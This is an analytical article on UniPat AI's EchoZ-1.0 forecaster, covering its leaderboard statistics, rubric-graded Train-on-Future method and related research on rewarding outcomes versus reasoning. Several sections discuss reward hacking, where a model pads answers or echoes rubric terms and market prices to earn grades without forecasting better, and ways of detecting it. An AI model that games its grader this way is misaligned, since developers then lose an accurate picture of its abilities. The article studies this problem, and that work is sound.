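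The remaining test, in which new models settled within 5.4 days, suggests that a newcomer's rank doesn't keep rising and falling for months. The test cannot show that the ranking separates models two points apart. That would take 237,000 independent win-or-lose matches, or 9,500 if matches typically ended 0.6 to 0.4. Ratings calculated from all past matches also change less as matches accumulate, whether or not they are accurate. *Evolving with Open Worlds* found that a single day's results on its own daily questions varied too much to rank systems reliably, and averaged results over several consecutive days.

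Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a comparison of several ranking methods in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had equal numbers of comparisons. With unequal numbers, a newer model could look stronger than it was. Jason Mars, one of the researchers, said, "You need many, many games to know what the truth is." Echo's matched forecasts correct for timing, but a newcomer still has fewer matches than the others. Neither UniPat nor Machine Heart says how many matches each model had played when EchoZ-1.0 took first place.

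### The missing confidence intervals

A confidence interval would answer the question more directly than any of the four tests, but UniPat's two releases and Machine Heart's article don't include one.

The bootstrap is the usual way to get an interval for a Bradley–Terry rating. A computer draws a new set of questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratings. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. For Echo, each draw should take whole questions with all their forecasts, because drawing single matches would treat seven forecasts of one event as seven separate pieces of evidence.

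Other benchmarks publish such intervals, and theirs are much wider than two points. In *DiagnosticIQ*, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with a rating of 1727 and an interval from 1711 to 1742. *ProReviewer* (2026), which rates AI systems that review scientific papers, has an example closer to Echo's. On one of its four criteria, TreeReview comes first with 1158 (interval 1055 to 1261), ahead of ProReviewer with 1149 (1102 to 1205). Because the intervals overlap so much, the nine-point lead is no reason to prefer one system over the other.

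These benchmarks have different tasks and amounts of data, so their intervals don't apply to Echo. Separate intervals can also exaggerate the uncertainty in the lead when two models have answered the same questions, because part of the error affects both. An interval for the lead itself would be most useful. If it ran from −1 to 5 points, EchoZ-1.0 would probably be ahead of Gemini, but an interval from −18 to 22 wouldn't show which model was ahead.

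### What outsiders can check

UniPat built and runs the leaderboard, so it controls the questions, how answers are resolved, the value of σ, and how each model runs, including its tools. Even if a developer makes such choices honestly, its model's score can come out too high. For example, if it tests five equally good versions of a model, each with a standard error of 10 points and independent errors, the top scorer will on average land about 12 points above its true level. UniPat doesn't mention in either of its releases how many versions of EchoZ it tried before listing this one.

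UniPat AI answers such doubts with the public record on Echo's website. In the GlobeNewswire release, the company says the record includes timestamps and the forecasts that turned out wrong, and it invites independent audits.

If the records are as complete as the company says, an outsider could do most of the missing analysis. Counting the resolved questions would show how much evidence supports the ratings. The outsider could use the probabilities and outcomes to calculate each model's average Brier score and calibration, and to compare EchoZ-1.0 with Gemini on forecasts they made at the same time. A bootstrap over whole questions would then give an interval for the difference. Refitting the Elo ratings, unlike these calculations, would require UniPat's σ and the accompanying formula, though an outsider could try several curves to see which one reproduces the published numbers. The outsider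 could also check a sample of the resolutions against Polymarket or the original sources.

As of early December 2026, nobody outside UniPat appears to have published such a recalculation. The ratings and stress-test results therefore still come only from the company, although it says it has released the underlying data.

An outsider can't tell from a public table of old forecasts whether someone changed a number after the event, or left out questions on which EchoZ-1.0 did badly. *Foresight Arena* addresses the first problem with a procedure called commit–reveal. Before the deadline, each agent combines its forecasts with a secret number, computes a short code from them, and records the code on a public blockchain. The code doesn't reveal the forecasts, but a changed forecast would no longer match it. After the deadline, the agent publishes the forecasts and the secret number, and anyone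 can check them against the code. The outcomes come from the system that settles Polymarket's own contracts, so the organisers don't decide them. The list of questions for each round is also on the blockchain, which makes it hard to drop one later.

Neither UniPat nor Machine Heart describes a comparable safeguard for Echo. If Echo's website shows forecasts while questions are still open, outsiders could run a simpler check by saving a dated copy of every open question and comparing it with the company's final record after the events.

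## How was EchoZ-1.0 trained on events that had not happened yet?

UniPat AI credits EchoZ-1.0's forecasting to Train-on-Future, a method that grades the model's reasoning on questions whose outcomes are not yet known. The company says the method solves two problems with training on past events. The model can have access to the answer (data leakage), and outcomes are noisy, a problem Machine Heart calls "result-bias".

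### How answers leak into past questions

To train a forecaster on past events, a developer has the model forecast as if it were still an earlier date, then rewards it according to what happened. This works only if the model doesn't know the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Daniel Paleka and his colleagues, shows how hard this is to guarantee.

Search engines are one source of leaks. Many let users restrict results to pages published before a certain date, but the dates are unreliable. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to January to September 2024, returned a page that highlighted its Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine chooses and orders them. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned prominent results about American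 politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

Outcomes can also leak through the model's training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date as guidance for users, but some later material may get in. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 4.7 from a test whose questions had resolved by December 2025, because the model's training data ran to January 2026 and its forecasts showed signs of leakage.

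The choice of questions can reveal an answer. Suppose a developer in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that, for similar reasons, at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another could be answered without forecasting.

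Writing questions from old news articles creates a different bias, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple classifiers could use clues like this to answer over 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

Leaks inflate scores in a test, but they do more damage in training because they reward the model for finding or remembering answers, so it gets better at that instead of at forecasting. Training can also create new leaks. If a model learns who won an election and is then asked who won the primary held by the winner's party, it can work out the answer. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then always knows the recent past and practises only short-range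 forecasts.

### Lucky guesses and unlucky analysis

Even without leaks, the outcome of one event is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. UniPat AI argues that training on past outcomes rewards lucky guesses and punishes good analysis when something unlikely happens.

Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of passing. A model writes two answers, a careful one that concludes 20% and a careless one that concludes 60%. If the bill fails, the careful answer has the better Brier score, 0.04 against 0.36. If it passes, the careless answer has the better score, 0.16 against 0.64. Training would therefore push the model towards the careless answer one time in five.

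The careful answer still has the better expected score, 0.16 against 0.32, so averaging over a few questions would correct this mistake. Smaller differences take more questions to detect. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 40% has 0.22. On a single question, the 30% forecast scores better by 0.07 if the event doesn't happen and worse by 0.13 if it does. It takes about 84 independent questions for the average advantage of 0.01 to be as large as its typical random error, and several times more for it to be clear.

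This kind of noise makes training slow and expensive, but it doesn't teach the model anything false in the long run, because the Brier score rewards accurate probabilities on average. Leakage is worse in this respect, since adding more leaky questions doesn't help.

### Grades in place of outcomes

Train-on-Future starts with an automated pipeline that writes questions about coming events from live data. EchoZ-1.0 researches a question, reasons about it and makes a forecast. A grader then scores the reasoning from 1 to 5 on each criterion of a rubric. These scores serve as the training signal, even when the event is still months away.

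Machine Heart names two of the criteria. "Precursor and External Catalyst Evaluation" presumably assesses whether the model considers early signs of an event and outside developments that could trigger it. "Multi-Factor Causal Synthesis" presumably assesses whether the model explains how several causes work together or only lists them. According to the article, the scores depend on whether the reasoning identifies concrete factors and connects them causally.

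Neither Machine Heart nor UniPat's two press releases explain how the grades change the model. In a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the better ones more likely. If four answers receive average grades of 4.1, 3.6, 3.2 and 2.7, the mean is 3.4, so answers like the first two become more likely and answers like the last two less likely. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a forecaster in this way, with four attempts per event, but calculates the rewards from the outcomes.

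Using live questions removes most of the leaks described above. The model can search the whole web without date restrictions, because no page contains the answer. Questions can also take ten years to resolve, which would make them useless for training on outcomes. The outcome can't bias the grader either, so a careful forecast that a bill has a 20% chance of passing gets the same grade whether or not it passes.

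The model may still find other people's forecasts, such as a Polymarket price. Training on outcomes would often reward it for repeating that price, while a rubric that grades only the analysis would not directly reward this.

However, UniPat's contrast between training on the past and training on the future combines two changes. The training uses questions that are still open, and it rewards reasoning with a rubric instead of rewarding correct outcomes. Open questions prevent leakage whatever the reward is. A developer could have the model forecast them, wait for them to resolve, and train on the outcomes. The rubric avoids the wait and the noise in outcomes, but someone has to decide what good reasoning is.

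### How Automated Rubric Search works

UniPat uses the leaderboard to choose its rubrics. Its method, Automated Rubric Search, looks for a rubric that gives high grades to the models that have forecast well. Language models propose candidate rubrics, and a grader uses each one to score the reasoning of several AI models. The search ranks the models by average score, compares this ranking with their ranking by Elo rating, and revises the rubrics to bring the two rankings closer together. It does this separately for each subject area.

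The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five models and two candidate rubrics:

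| Model | Elo rank | Average grade, rubric X | Rank, rubric X | Average grade, rubric Y | Rank, rubric Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.9 | 2 | 3.0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4.1 | 1 | 3.6 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3.4 | 3 | 3.9 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2.6 | 5 | 2.7 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 2.8 | 4 | 3.3 | 3 |

For rubric X, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For rubric Y, they add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. The search would keep X and use a language model to improve it, perhaps by adding a criterion or making one more specific. It would drop Y or rewrite it heavily.

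Some evidence suggests that a judge can rank models correctly without seeing the right answers. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) turned five well-known benchmarks into open-ended tasks and ranked models by pairwise comparisons of their answers. The resulting Elo rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with rankings by accuracy. But those benchmarks have known answers, and a judge may recognise a correct one, whereas on an open forecasting question it can only assess the argument. Pairwise comparison also worked substantially better than direct evaluation, and a grade from 1 to 5 is closer to direct evaluation.

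### The politics rubric

UniPat AI says its best rubric for politics has 20 criteria, and it describes two of them. "Absence signal recognition" means treating the fact that nothing happened as evidence. The "words vs. deeds distinction" separates social media statements from executive actions. UniPat says the search found all the criteria from data, without relying on human intuition.

Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing by the end of June. Bills that pass in time have usually had a committee hearing by the start of the month, say 80% of them, compared with 20% of bills that don't. On 1 June there has still been no hearing. The chance of passing is now

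(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.10

so the missing hearing has cut it from 30% to about 10%. A model that only summarises news articles could easily overlook this, because newspapers seldom report that a committee didn't meet.

Research at FutureSearch independently supports the other criterion. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters examine 130 of the weakest forecasts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, and the experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. In politics and business, these errors were generally failures to judge whether leaders would do what they had said or to understand the leaders' incentives.

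One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days. Their union had threatened an indefinite strike, and its president said there would be "no going back". The agent gave a strike a 72% chance. A more accurate system built by the same researchers gave 30%, because negotiations had made progress on five of seven demands and the union usually allowed the government a grace period. No such strike took place. The agent had also read the president's statement that the union would meet again before deciding, but left it out of its final analysis. A grader checking whether the agent distinguished statements from actions might well have caught the mistake.

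Another of their cases shows that a sensible criterion can make a forecast worse. Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a recycling and circular-economy bill during 2025 without holding it. The Opus agent gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year, and it passed. An agent that put more weight on the missing votes would have given it an even lower chance. The criterion can lead a model to consider what hasn't happened, but the model still has to estimate how much that matters.

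### Where past outcomes come back in

UniPat AI says that EchoZ-1.0's reasoning can be evaluated without waiting for outcomes, which is true of each training question. Past outcomes still influence Train-on-Future through the choice of rubric, because the search for a rubric compares it with Elo ratings calculated from events that have already resolved.

This reduces the noise, because one surprising vote can reverse the reward for a single answer but has much less effect on a ranking based on hundreds of questions. However, the ranking contains very little information. Twelve models can be ordered in about 479 million ways, so a complete ranking provides no more information than 29 yes-or-no answers, however many forecasts went into it. The search has to find up to 20 criteria for one subject from this information.

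The ranking is also uncertain, since GPT-5.2 moved between second and ninth place depending on the value of σ. If one of 12 models drops that far and the rest keep their order, a rubric that matched the old ranking perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.80 with the new one, even though both rankings come from the same forecasts and outcomes. Ratings for a single subject are based on fewer questions and are presumably even less certain.

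Lessons from one period may not hold in the next. Separating social media posts from executive actions is good advice for forecasting American politics in 2026, but it might matter less under a president who rarely posts. A search that relies on a few months of outcomes can't easily distinguish a lasting rule of good forecasting from a pattern specific to those months.

### Matches by chance

With so few models, a useless rubric can look good by luck. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, their Spearman correlation averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.30 for 12 models. A single useless rubric would rarely score above 0.6, but a search tries many rubrics and keeps the best. The best of 10 independent useless rubrics would typically reach a correlation of about 0.5, the best of 100 about 0.7, and the best of 1,000 more than 0.8.

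Real candidates aren't worthless or unrelated, so these figures are only a reason to be cautious about a high correlation. Revising the rubrics over several rounds makes the problem worse, since each round fits them to the same 12 ranks, and so does using a long list of criteria. If the search can give each criterion any positive or negative weight, 20 criteria are generally enough to reproduce any order of 12 models exactly, including a random one. Neither Machine Heart nor UniPat's releases mention how the criteria are weighted.

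RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* found similar problems in AI grading more generally. Automatically optimised grading prompts did worse than simple ones, often because they added noise or overfitted the validation data. Splitting a rubric into separate criteria also gave consistently worse results than using it whole. RAND studied how accurately AI systems grade open-ended answers, so its findings may not apply to forecasting. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a 20-part rubric found by automated search is better than a short one written by an experienced forecaster.

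The standard safeguard is to test the rubric on data that the search didn't use. UniPat could choose a rubric using questions that resolved in January and February, then see how well it predicts the ranking on questions from April. It could also leave a few models out of the search and check whether the rubric ranks them correctly. Neither the releases nor Machine Heart's article reports such a test or gives the final rubrics' correlations.

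### Better models and better answers

A rubric can also rank models correctly for reasons that don't help in training. Stronger models tend to write clearer, better organised text and may also forecast better, so a rubric that rewarded only good writing could closely match the Elo ranking. But training compares several answers from one model, often to the same question, and the best-written answer may not contain the best forecast. Training with this rubric would then improve the model's writing but not its forecasts.

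Liptay and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank ten features of good forecasting by how prominent they were in each agent's reasoning. The features came from a framework by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and people trained in it became 6–12% more accurate in a randomised trial. One feature, asking in advance why a forecast might be wrong, was among the three most prominent in 38% of the explanations by the researchers' most accurate system, compared with less than 10% for each of three ordinary agents. This suggests that a language model can pick out features of reasoning that are associated with accuracy. But the best system's explanations also had a structure that the others lacked. Human experts concluded that this made the comparison unrealistic for two of the ten features, and the researchers left those out of their direct comparison.

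UniPat could check its rubrics by collecting pairs of answers that the same model gave to the same question, but with different grades and probabilities. After the events resolved, it could count how often the higher-graded answer had the better Brier score. Over a few thousand questions, this would show whether higher grades go with better forecasts as well as better forecasters.

### Learning to please the grader

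Even a good rubric can stop working once a model trains on it. Before training, a model might mention a missing committee hearing because it is relevant to the forecast. During training, answers that mention such absences receive higher grades, so the model may start including one in every answer, relevant or not. Researchers call this reward hacking when the grades go up but the forecasts don't improve.

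A grader's mistakes, unlike the noise in outcomes, don't average out. If the grader gives an extra half point to any answer that cites a historical precedent, more training strengthens the model's habit of citing them. UniPat could limit the damage by rerunning the rubric search as new outcomes arrive and including the trained model among those it ranks. If the rubric then placed EchoZ-1.0 far above its Elo rank, the rubric would need changing. There is no mention in the published accounts of whether UniPat does this.

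High grades alone are therefore weak evidence of good forecasting, even though the two can improve together. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reports that a model's average reasoning score rose from 2.76 to 5.17 out of 6 after forecasting training. This doesn't show that training on the reasoning would produce better forecasts.

A grader that looks only at the reasoning would give the same score to two answers with the same excellent analysis, even if one concluded 70% and the other 90%. Nothing in training would then correct an overconfident model. Good analysis does sometimes end in a poorly chosen probability. One common error the experts identified for Liptay and colleagues was working out a very good forecast and then retreating to a more conservative number.

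UniPat may deal with this by scoring predictions as well as reasoning. Machine Heart writes that Echo grades reasoning "instead of scoring only final predictions", which doesn't rule that out. In its GlobeNewswire release, UniPat AI says that its criteria capture "reasoning structure as well as outcome alignment". That might mean that outcomes are part of the reward for questions that have resolved, or it might only refer to the comparison with Elo ratings.

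### What UniPat has disclosed about the training

The press releases and Machine Heart's article give the general design of Train-on-Future, the names of four criteria, and the length of the politics rubric. They don't include a complete rubric, the number of training questions, the period the questions covered, the grading model, or the training algorithm.

The accounts of Echo also lack ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. UniPat's four stress tests all concern the leaderboard. Their results would be the same if EchoZ-1.0 ranked first entirely because of a strong base model or the software that splits a question among several agents during forecasting.

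The most useful ablation would be to test the base model, without EchoZ-1.0's training, on the leaderboard with the same search tools and agents. The difference in scores would measure the effect of the training. A second version, trained with a short rubric written by human forecasters, would show whether the automated search for rubrics improves forecasts enough to justify the effort. A third could be trained on the outcomes of the same questions after they resolve. Most questions from early 2026 have probably resolved by now, so UniPat should already have the data.

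## Does rewarding good reasoning work better than rewarding correct outcomes?

UniPat argues for Train-on-Future because it considers past outcomes a poor training signal: answers leak, and single results are noisy. Other groups have trained forecasters on outcomes, and one has trained them on rubric grades. Their experiments don't involve EchoZ-1.0, but they show how serious the two problems are and how well a rubric avoids them.

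### Learning from 5,120 resolved events

*Future-as-Label*, a paper from the company Lightning Rod Labs, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The model read news published before a cutoff date, and the reward for each forecast was its logarithmic score.

To prevent leakage, the researchers excluded articles with missing or ambiguous dates. They wrote each question only from news published before the question's cutoff, so the wording couldn't hint at the outcome, and they used only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked up the answers in later sources without seeing any forecasts. These precautions don't catch articles that publishers updated without changing the date. Alibaba also released Qwen3 in April 2025, after the last training forecasts in January, so Qwen3's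 training data could have included reports of some outcomes.

All the test questions date from February 2025 or later. On 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, training lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.211, and the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model scored 0.239. On 500 automatically generated questions, training lowered the score from 0.243 to 0.198, compared with 0.226 for the larger model and 0.248 for the median forecast.

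The model's scores kept improving during training, so noisy outcomes did not stop it from learning. Each of the 160 updates used 32 questions, and together they covered the training set exactly once.

The untrained model, however, was barely better than always forecasting 50%, and much of the gain may have come from better calibration. The researchers sorted the Metaculus forecasts into ten bands by probability and averaged the gaps between the forecasts and how often the events happened. The average gap was about 22 percentage points before training and 10 after. Shifting the untrained forecasts to close the gap in each band would have lowered the Brier score by at least 0.2175² = 0.047, compared with a total improvement of 0.068. That correction uses hindsight, so a method such as Platt scaling would achieve less in practice. But the comparison doesn't include a recalibrated base model,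 so it is hard to tell how much the training improved the analysis itself.

### When noise does get in the way

Levy (2026) got much worse results from rewarding outcomes in his Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. To isolate the effect of noise, he trained three copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. He rewarded the first copy for getting close to the answer. For the second, he treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a random "yes" or "no" with that chance, and rewarded the model for getting close to 100 after a "yes" or 0 after a "no". He rewarded the third only for using the right format.

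The first copy got about 75% of the problems right. The copy trained on random draws got about 65% after 512 examples, slightly less than the copy that had learned only the format, which got 67.5%. Levy also trained models on real questions that had already resolved, and they ended up forecasting 50% for everything. Training worked better when he replaced the outcomes with current Polymarket prices, though he then also measured success by how close the forecasts were to those prices.

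The training algorithm was partly responsible for this result, so it supports UniPat less strongly than it seems to. Levy used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that scores several answers to the same question and compares each score with their average. The original version also divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. *Future-as-Label* leaves out this division.

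Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and a model gives it four different probabilities. The table shows how far each forecast's reward, the negative Brier score, is above or below the average of the four.

| Forecast | If the event doesn't happen | If it happens | Expected value | Expected value with the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.065 | −0.235 | +0.005 | +0.64 |
| 20% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.015 | +0.42 |
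| 30% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 | −0.11 |
| 40% | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.025 | −0.94 |

On average, the correct forecast of 20% does best without the division, but 10% does best with it. When the unlikely event happens, the four scores are far apart, so the division shrinks them most in the cases that should push the forecasts up.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derived the general effect for large groups. For a yes-or-no event with probability q, training with the division aims at

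q′ = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the scores if the event happens and σ₀ is the standard deviation if it doesn't. In the example these are 0.168 and 0.057, so the model would learn to say about 8% instead of 20%. More data would not correct this error.

They also trained the same model with and without the division. With the division, the model's Brier and logarithmic scores got steadily worse, while it picked the right outcome about as often as before. In a note added to his thesis in October 2026, Levy writes that he hadn't known about this problem and that it weakens his results on outcome-based training. His training sets and models were also much smaller than those in *Future-as-Label*, so the division may not be the only reason his models failed.

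### Replaying past events

Qwen3-32B was given its news articles, but a forecasting agent has to find its own. Training such an agent on past events requires a search engine that returns only what was available at the time. *Forecast-Dojo* provides one, combining 1,568 resolved Polymarket events with 18.8 million news articles. On each forecast date, the agent can search only articles dated that day or earlier. The environment can score each forecast as soon as the agent commits to it.

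The researchers, most of them at Georgia Tech, added two safeguards against wrong dates. The last forecast comes at least two days before the market's closing date, because reports on the final day may already reveal the result. They also had Claude Opus 4.6 check the most relevant articles for signs of the outcome and removed any event where it found a leak.

In their own experiment, they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a larger model's research transcripts, without using outcomes as rewards. Its Brier score on 230 later events fell from 0.924 to 0.749. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice what the usual version gives for a yes-or-no forecast. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771 on these events, so the model went from worse than an uninformed guess to slightly better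 than one.

Ye and colleagues then used the environment to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, with outcome rewards. The training set had 1,028 events, with about four forecast dates per event. All the training forecasts were for dates after the model's release, so it couldn't have learned the outcomes beforehand. On the 230 later events, its score, where lower is better, improved from 0.731 to 0.626, and the 95% intervals around the two scores don't overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 with the same tools. On 343 questions from FutureX, another forecasting test, the trained model improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

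Ye and colleagues also tested whether the model had become better at finding evidence or better at judging it. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then had several models forecast from each set without searching. Every model scored better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. With no articles, it still scored better by 0.035. Outcome rewards mainly taught this model to choose better probabilities, which is the part of forecasting that is hardest to grade without knowing the outcome.

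### Grading the reasoning

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the published method closest to UniPat's. The researchers, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, cite Echo as a system that selects rubrics for different subjects, and say that work of this kind leaves open how to design criteria for forecasting and how to reward the individual steps of a long investigation. They did not test EchoZ-1.0.

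They wrote their own rubric instead of searching for one. It has 15 criteria, each marked from 0 to 2, covering the choice of searches, the quality of the evidence, the reasoning, the probabilities and the agent's notes. Another model, GLM-5.2, applies the rubric and is not shown the outcome. The average grade becomes a reward between 0 and 1, but an answer that contains an invented fact, uses a leaked result or has another serious error gets −1.

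The agent regularly records its findings and current probabilities in a notebook, clears the rest of its working text, and continues from the notes. GLM-5.2 grades each stretch of work between entries separately, which is an advantage over outcome rewards. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a yes-or-no result reveals little about which search or step of reasoning helped.

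Chai and colleagues started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is also the base of UniPat's mathematics model. They first trained Qwen on example transcripts for 1,646 questions to teach it to use the notebook, selecting the transcripts without regard to whether their forecasts had been right. They then trained it on rubric grades for another 680 questions, all still open at the time.

For this second stage, they compared GRPO with an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction, while GRPO compares attempts with one another. PPO also limits how far one update can change the model.

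Training ended on 25 August 2026, and the tests used questions from the end of August onwards. The models, DeepForecaster-PPO and DeepForecaster-GRPO, answered 126 questions from Polymarket and 229 from ForecastBench. The table gives their Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 1, along with those of two versions trained without the notebook or the example transcripts. The Polymarket scores for those two versions come from their reported margins against the market.

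| Test and agent system | Before rubric training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, no notebook | 0.221 | 0.238 | 0.162 |
| Polymarket, with notebook and examples | 0.162 | 0.147 | 0.160 |
| ForecastBench, no notebook | 0.198 | 0.197 | 0.179 |
| ForecastBench, with notebook and examples | 0.192 | 0.151 | 0.176 |

Rubric training usually helped, but by very different amounts. On the Polymarket questions, the best model's score fell by 0.074 (lower is better). The notebook accounts for 0.028 of this, the example transcripts for 0.031, and the rubric for only 0.015. On ForecastBench, the rubric accounts for 0.041 of the 0.047 improvement. With the same rubric but no notebook, PPO made the Polymarket forecasts worse.

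Some of these differences may be due to chance. If two models' forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points on evenly balanced questions, the difference between their Brier scores over 126 questions has a standard error of about 0.013. PPO's 0.015 gain with the notebook is about that size. The 0.041 gain on ForecastBench is more convincing, but the results table has no confidence intervals for either gain.

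DeepForecaster-PPO did well against larger models on the Polymarket questions and ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.205 on the Polymarket questions and 0.184 on ForecastBench, while the best scores among the other outside models were 0.153 and 0.175, respectively. These models worked without the notebook, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric. The Polymarket price scored 0.134, better than every model. The ranking was different on FutureX's simplest questions, where PPO left the score unchanged at 81.1%, GRPO raised it to 82.9%, and Kimi K2.6, which had no forecasting training, came first with 84.7%.

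Some evidence suggests that rubric-trained models can be well calibrated. DeepForecaster-PPO was at least 90% confident in 26 of its Polymarket forecasts, and all 26 were right. The untrained model was more than 80% confident in 42% of its forecasts, but only 77% of those were right. The rubric may have helped because it includes criteria for whether a probability has a defensible basis and whether each change is in proportion to the new evidence.

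### Do reasoning errors matter?

Chai and colleagues examined 150 attempts by leading AI agents to answer 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them, so the researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal such errors.

The same finding could count against rubrics. If an agent that overstates its evidence is right as often as one that doesn't, training it to stop may not improve its forecasts. But the study used only 30 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Counting correct predictions is also a crude measure, since forecasts of 95% and 55% are both counted as correct if the event happens. Comparing Brier scores over several hundred questions would show more clearly whether these errors make forecasts worse.

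Chai and colleagues also prove that grading each stretch of work would reduce noise without changing the average direction of training, provided that each grade equals the change in the expected final reward during that stretch. Their rubric doesn't measure that change directly. A careful search that finds nothing useful can earn full marks even though it doesn't improve the forecast.

With imperfect grades, the choice depends on the amount of data. Suppose the noise in an outcome reward has a variance of 1 per question, and the noise in a rubric reward has a variance of only 0.09, but the rubric also has a constant error of 0.1. After n questions, the expected squared errors are

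- outcome reward: 1/n
- rubric reward: 0.09/n + 0.01

The rubric is more accurate up to 91 questions, and the outcome reward is more accurate after that. The real values for forecasting are unknown, but the rubric would need a much smaller error than in this example to remain more accurate over thousands of questions. Chai and colleagues used 680 questions, and *Future-as-Label* used 5,120.

### Pleasing the grader

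*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models misled the grader by writing long evaluations of their own answers. Chai and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling GLM-5.2 not to reward length, self-praise or the rubric's own vocabulary. After rubric training, the models' answers were still 14% longer with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO. The extra text may be useful reasoning, so it doesn't prove that the models were gaming the grader.

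A grader can also be too generous. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment on reasoning tasks other than forecasting, in which a small language model grading with a rubric gave full marks to 573 of 600 answers. If every attempt at a question gets full marks, GRPO can't improve the model by comparing them.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect when a model is gaming its grader. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model from a different family grades the same answers as the usual grader. If the usual grades rise while the stronger model's grades fall, the trained model is probably exploiting its grader. Comparing the grades with the eventual Brier scores would be especially useful for the PPO version without the notebook. If its grades rose while its Polymarket forecasts got worse, gaming would be a likely explanation. If its forecasts got worse and its grades didn't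 rise, the training itself probably failed.

Chai and colleagues' rubric also makes it possible for a model to earn credit by looking up market prices. One criterion rewards anchoring a forecast on a past frequency, a market price or a breakdown into scenarios, and the agents could search for Polymarket prices. In one case, DeepForecaster-GRPO had to forecast whether anyone would say "leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. It started at 4%, then learned that a main character was half leprechaun, found a high price for "yes" on Polymarket, and raised its forecast to 94%. Someone did say the word. Using the price was sensible, but a model that learns to look for prices will get closer to the market's forecasts without getting better at analysis. Repeating the test with prices hidden would show how much of the improvement remains.

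### Comparing the training signals

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on live questions with outcome rewards. Every evening, the models forecast events due to resolve the next day. The system stored their work, looked up the answers 24 hours later, and then updated the models. Accuracy, probability scores and calibration all improved over successive rounds. Han and colleagues cite UniPat's work and criticise its rubric rewards for leaving a gap between what the training rewards and the aim of accurate prediction.

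| Training signal | When feedback arrives | Noise in a single reward | Leakage | Gaming the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past outcomes, supplied articles (*Future-as-Label*) | At once | High | Possible through article dates or earlier training | No grader to persuade |
| Past outcomes, dated search (*Forecast-Dojo*) | At once | High, and shared by all forecasts of an event | Possible, with more articles to check | No grader to persuade |
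| Live outcomes (Han and colleagues) | The next day | High | Very unlikely | No grader to persuade |
| Rubric on open questions (Chai and colleagues) | At once | Lower, but errors can be systematic | Very unlikely | Possible |

Noise is a better argument for rubrics than leakage, because live questions avoid leakage with either kind of reward. However, the results with outcome rewards show that a few thousand questions and a suitable algorithm can overcome the noise.

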